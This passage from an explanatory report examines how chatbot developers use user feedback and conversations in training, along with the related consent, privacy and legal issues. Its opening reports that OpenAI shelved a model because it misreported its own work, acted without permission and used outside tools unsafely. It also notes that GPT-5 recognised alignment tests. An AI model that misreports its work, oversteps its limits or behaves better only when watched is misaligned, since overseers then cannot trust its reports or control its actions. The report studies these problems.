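The clearest evidence that a behaviour test can stop a launch came later that month, on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reports in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

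Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Separate evaluations found two problems with the model, and it did worse than its predecessor in both evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

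OpenAI's May 2025 promise listed deception as a launch-blocking problem, and OpenAI kept that promise even though it meant giving up a more capable product. This is much stronger evidence than a good score on a model it wanted to release anyway. It doesn't settle how OpenAI would handle another model like HH, the version of GPT-4o that users preferred and testers distrusted. GPT-6.1 Astra failed measured tests, and nothing in the reports indicates that users had tried it and loved it. An agent that exceeds its instructions can also embarrass a company much faster than a model that overpraises users' work.

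Passing such tests proves less than failing them. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples. Apollo couldn't rule out that the model behaved better in tests than in real use, although it found no consistent link between this awareness and deception within individual test environments. OpenAI similarly warns that finding no failures in a test of GPT-6 Astra doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

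### What developers disclose

Outsiders can check very little of this unless developers say how they use reactions in training. Meta has disclosed the most, including which signals it tried, the weights it gave to heart reactions and the version that failed. Cursor has described its reward hacks and given an example of its reward for code suggestions, but it reported its A/B results without sample sizes.

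OpenAI's disclosures are patchier. It explained the thumbs reward only after the April update had gone wrong, and has never published the reward's weight. According to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI continuously trains the router, which decides which model answers a message, on signals such as users switching models and the answers they prefer. This is direct optimisation, but it is fairly contained because the router can only choose among models OpenAI has already tested. The router could still learn to send people to whichever model flatters them most.

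The GPT-5 system card says only that the training data includes information that users "provide or generate", which could mean conversations, ratings or both. The equivalent passage for GPT-6 Astra mentions only "diverse datasets". OpenAI is more open about using user feedback to test its models. It tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and checks whether the model makes the same mistake.

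Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its search for failures and its work on sycophancy, but these don't establish whether it uses ratings elsewhere in its training. Reviewing a later OpenAI card in *GPT-5.6*, thezvi complains that it lacks many things an Anthropic card would include. Google offers side-by-side choices in AI Studio, but that alone doesn't show whether it uses the answers to train a model, compare versions, or both.

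The most useful disclosure for judging direct optimisation would state which user signals entered the reward, how much weight they had, and how sycophantic the same model was when trained without them. A developer that had run that comparison could publish all of this in a few lines.

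## Consent and privacy when conversations become training data

Developers disclose little about how they use user signals in the reward, but privacy laws require them to describe what data they collect and what they may do with it. Their terms mostly let them train on conversations unless the user objects. Few people read privacy policies, so it's doubtful that most users have meaningfully agreed to this.

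### What six developers told their users

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford collected 28 privacy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They coded the documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

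They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence for Amazon is a notice in its chatbot, because its written policies don't mention AI training. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

The paper also reports that four of the six companies seem to train on children's chats, but the evidence for this is weaker. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred it from the companies accepting users aged 13 and over, but one of the paper's tables lists Amazon as not accepting teenagers.

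The study covers what companies disclosed, so it can't establish what they did, but it shows how hard it is for users to find out. OpenAI spread the relevant information over at least six documents, and even professional researchers found it difficult to piece together.

### Anthropic's change in 2025

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. In August 2025 it announced a new training setting, which its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents as a choice for users. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to choose. After that, they couldn't keep using Claude until they did. The pop-up's training switch was on by default, so anyone who accepted the new terms without changing it agreed to training. King and colleagues classify this as opt-out.

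Anthropic also extended its data retention period from 30 days to five years for people who allow training. The change applied to free users and paying subscribers on the Pro and Max plans, but not to business, government or education customers.

This change reduced protection for people who click through pop-ups, although Anthropic made it hard to miss. Anthropic's opt-out is broader than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a Claude user turns the setting off, Anthropic stops using their earlier chats for future training as well as new ones. OpenAI promises only to leave out new conversations. Anthropic may still use chats flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse.

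### The terms compared

The table shows the terms for personal accounts. The Microsoft row, the retention entries for OpenAI and Meta, and the entries on minors for Anthropic and Google come from King and colleagues, so those terms may have changed since 2025.

| Developer | Training on chats | How long it keeps chats | Minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default, with an opt-out | Some indefinitely | Parents can control training on linked teen accounts |
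| Anthropic | Depends on a setting the user can turn off | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | No users under 18 |
| Google | On unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | 18 months by default, up to 3 years if a person reviewed the chat | Ages 13–18 only if they opt in |
| Meta | On, with a form for objecting in the EU and UK | No fixed limit | Excludes public posts by under-18s in the EU |
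| Microsoft | On by default, with an opt-out | Not indefinitely | Excludes signed-in users under 18 |

Users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, can opt out of having their chats used for training by turning off a setting called Keep activity. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, this also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, so someone who wants Gemini to search their email has to leave the setting on.

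Whether Meta lets users opt out of training depends on where they live. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people who use its chatbot can't opt out. In Europe, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) promised a form for objecting, but accounts of what the form covers conflict. Hamburg's data protection authority wrote that users could object to training on their public posts but not on their conversations with the chatbot (Datenschutz Hamburg, *Meta starts AI training with personal data*, 2025). A copy of the form from two months later covers both. Cole (2026) reports in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that in October 2026 a journalist with a US account found the option only when she made her computer appear to be in London, and then got an error page when she tried to use it.

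Businesses generally get better terms than individual users. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' conversations by default, and King and colleagues call this difference a two-tier system. But when customers message a company that uses Meta's AI, Meta may use their messages and feedback to improve the AI.

Some companies use conversations for more than training. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI in most regions to choose which posts and ads to show them (Meta, 2025). Google states that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads.

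### When a rating overrides an opt-out

The exception for rated conversations in OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* is easy to trigger by accident. Someone who has opted out might discuss a diagnosis with ChatGPT for an hour, then press thumbs-down because one answer was repetitive. OpenAI could then train on the whole conversation.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID, and may use it for training. The rule also applies to business accounts, so one employee can make a work conversation available for training by rating an answer, unless the account's owner has disabled ratings.

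Google's exception may be the broadest. If a user sends feedback while the Keep activity setting is off, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. These chats could include conversations the user wasn't rating.

Developers have a good reason to want the conversation, since a thumbs-down is nearly useless without the answer it refers to. But few people would expect one click to undo a privacy setting. A developer could offer two buttons, one that sends only the rating and one that also sends the conversation. The developer would collect fewer conversations but would know that users had meant to share them.

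The terms are vaguer about implicit feedback. OpenAI's page on training covers conversations and ratings but doesn't mention regenerated answers, copied text or return visits. Google lists interaction logs among the data it collects, and keeps information about how often someone uses Gemini until they delete their Google account. If a user opts out of training on their chats, a developer may therefore still use data about their behaviour to choose between versions of a chatbot.

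### What models remember

Language models can memorise and repeat parts of their training text. Suppose a conversation used for training contains a ten-digit phone number. A model that wasn't trained on the number would have a one in ten billion chance of producing it. If training raises the probability of each correct digit to 90%, the chance of producing the whole number after the right prompt is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Memorisation is more likely when the same text appears many times in the training data.

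King and colleagues cite a 2023 attack in which Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. ChatGPT eventually stopped repeating it and produced passages from its training data, some with real people's contact details. Those passages came from the web, so the attack doesn't show that chatbots leak users' conversations, but a model trained to imitate conversations could memorise them in the same way.

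The risk depends on how the developer uses the conversation logs. Training a model to reproduce a conversation exposes the model to every word, including personal details. A reward model also takes the conversation as input, but it outputs only a score, so extracting a phone number from it would be much harder. The average result of an A/B test with a million users reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Using reactions only to compare versions is therefore also better for privacy, though the developer still has to store the logs. Stored data can leak without any training. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted over 50 ChatGPT users' images online (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*).

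Deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Anthropic acknowledges that when a user opts out, their data stays in finished models and in training runs already under way. Datenschutz Hamburg describes the influence of training data as impossible to remove with current technology. A developer could still remove it by retraining the model from scratch without the conversation, but no company is likely to do that for one user's request.

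### How well the protections work

**Removing identifiers** is the most basic protection. A filter can delete names, addresses and phone numbers, but a message such as "I teach the only class in an island school and haven't told the head about my epilepsy" contains none of these. Anyone who knows the school could identify the teacher. King and colleagues recount that contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying information, and that the reporters identified at least one person.

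Separating a chat from the user's account also makes it harder to delete. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history, because it has disconnected those chats from the account.

**Aggregation thresholds** hide any pattern that too few people share. Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations, works partly this way. Suppose a company reports a topic only when at least 20 people have discussed it. The report would not mention the one teacher with epilepsy, but if a topic appears, someone who knows that 19 colleagues discussed it can infer that a twentieth person did. Thresholds also protect only the report. If the company trains a model on the underlying conversations, the training data still includes those the report leaves out.

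**Differential privacy** limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. In its standard form, a training method must satisfy

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

for every set of possible results, and the same with "with" and "without" swapped. The number ε sets how much privacy a person can lose, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit fails. For language models, developers usually achieve this by capping how much each example can change the weights and then adding random noise.

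Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that your conversations were in the training data. If the model was trained with differential privacy, then ignoring δ, studying it could raise that probability to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is about 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1, and 99.97% for ε = 8. A company that advertises differential privacy without publishing ε has promised very little.

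The protection also depends on whether the limit applies to each conversation or to each person. If each conversation has an ε of 0.1, someone with 50 conversations has a total ε of up to 5, and the attacker's certainty could reach 99.3%.

The noise that keeps a model from learning much from any one person also keeps it from learning much from a dozen. As with a per-user cap on ratings, the model can therefore miss corrections from small groups. Differential privacy also doesn't stop the model from learning to flatter people, since it can learn that habit from the feedback of millions of users.

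**On-device learning** keeps the data on the user's phone or computer. The device calculates how the model's weights should change based on the user's reactions and sends only that change to the developer, which averages it with changes from other users. A change can still reveal which unusual words someone typed, so the developer also needs to add noise or use a method that lets it see only the average.

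Learning on the device suits a small model that predicts the next word on a keyboard. A chatbot with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, too much for a phone. If the chatbot runs on the company's servers, the company receives the conversation anyway, so learning on the device protects little. People can avoid sending their conversations to the company by running a smaller model on their own computer, though they give up some quality.

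### The law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows legal grounds for using personal data other than explicit consent, although Cole describes European law as requiring it. Google and Meta, in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe*, rely on "legitimate interests". A company can use this ground if it has a lawful interest, needs the personal data to pursue it, and doesn't override people's rights. Users can object, but the company doesn't have to ask them first.

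The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, depending on the case and on what people could reasonably expect. It also warned that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. The board gave general guidance and didn't rule on any company's approach, so Meta goes too far in saying the opinion affirmed that its original approach was legal.

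In December 2024, Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the courts may not accept the regulator's interpretation of the law.

South Korea's ruling on the chatbot Lee Luda is the closest precedent on whether vague terms count as consent. Scatter Lab had built the chatbot from private messages that users of its other apps had submitted for analysis. Its privacy policy mentioned developing new services, but in April 2021 the privacy regulator decided that this wasn't proper consent for training a chatbot and fined the company about 103 million won. Many chatbot developers use similarly broad phrases about improving their services, although most now mention AI training somewhere in their terms.

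The US has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on its power to stop unfair or deceptive practices. It has made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they trained on it. None of the three was a large language model developer, but the FTC could use the same remedy against a chatbot developer. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation and had reportedly asked about their privacy policies. A subpoena isn't a finding that either company broke the law.

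### Opt-in or opt-out

King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in consent, because most people never change a default. They also object to the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think makes people feel guilty for turning it off.

Developers reply that they need data from all kinds of users. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help its chatbot understand regional languages and cultural references. The argument has some merit, though the main problem with opt-in is skewed data rather than too little data. If 5% of 100 million users opted in, the developer would still have data from five million people. But suppose 20% of users are programmers, and 15% of them opt in, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. Programmers would then make up 60% of the people in the data. Reweighting couldn't correct for differences the developer hadn't recorded,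 such as how much people trust the company.

Opt-out gives better coverage than opt-in, but partly because it includes people who don't know about the setting. It can also miss the people with the most to hide, and a developer that looks for failures only in the remaining conversations may overlook the failures that matter most to those people. Neither system gets consent from the people users talk about, such as a sister or colleague they are complaining about.

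Google trains on typed chats unless the user opts out, but on voice recordings only if the user opts in. A developer could also set different defaults for different uses of the same conversation, counting reactions for A/B tests by default but asking before it trains on the text. It could ask everyone once, as Anthropic did, with neither answer selected in advance. To correct the skew caused by refusals, it could then take a random sample of the users who said no and pay them to share a few conversations of their choice.
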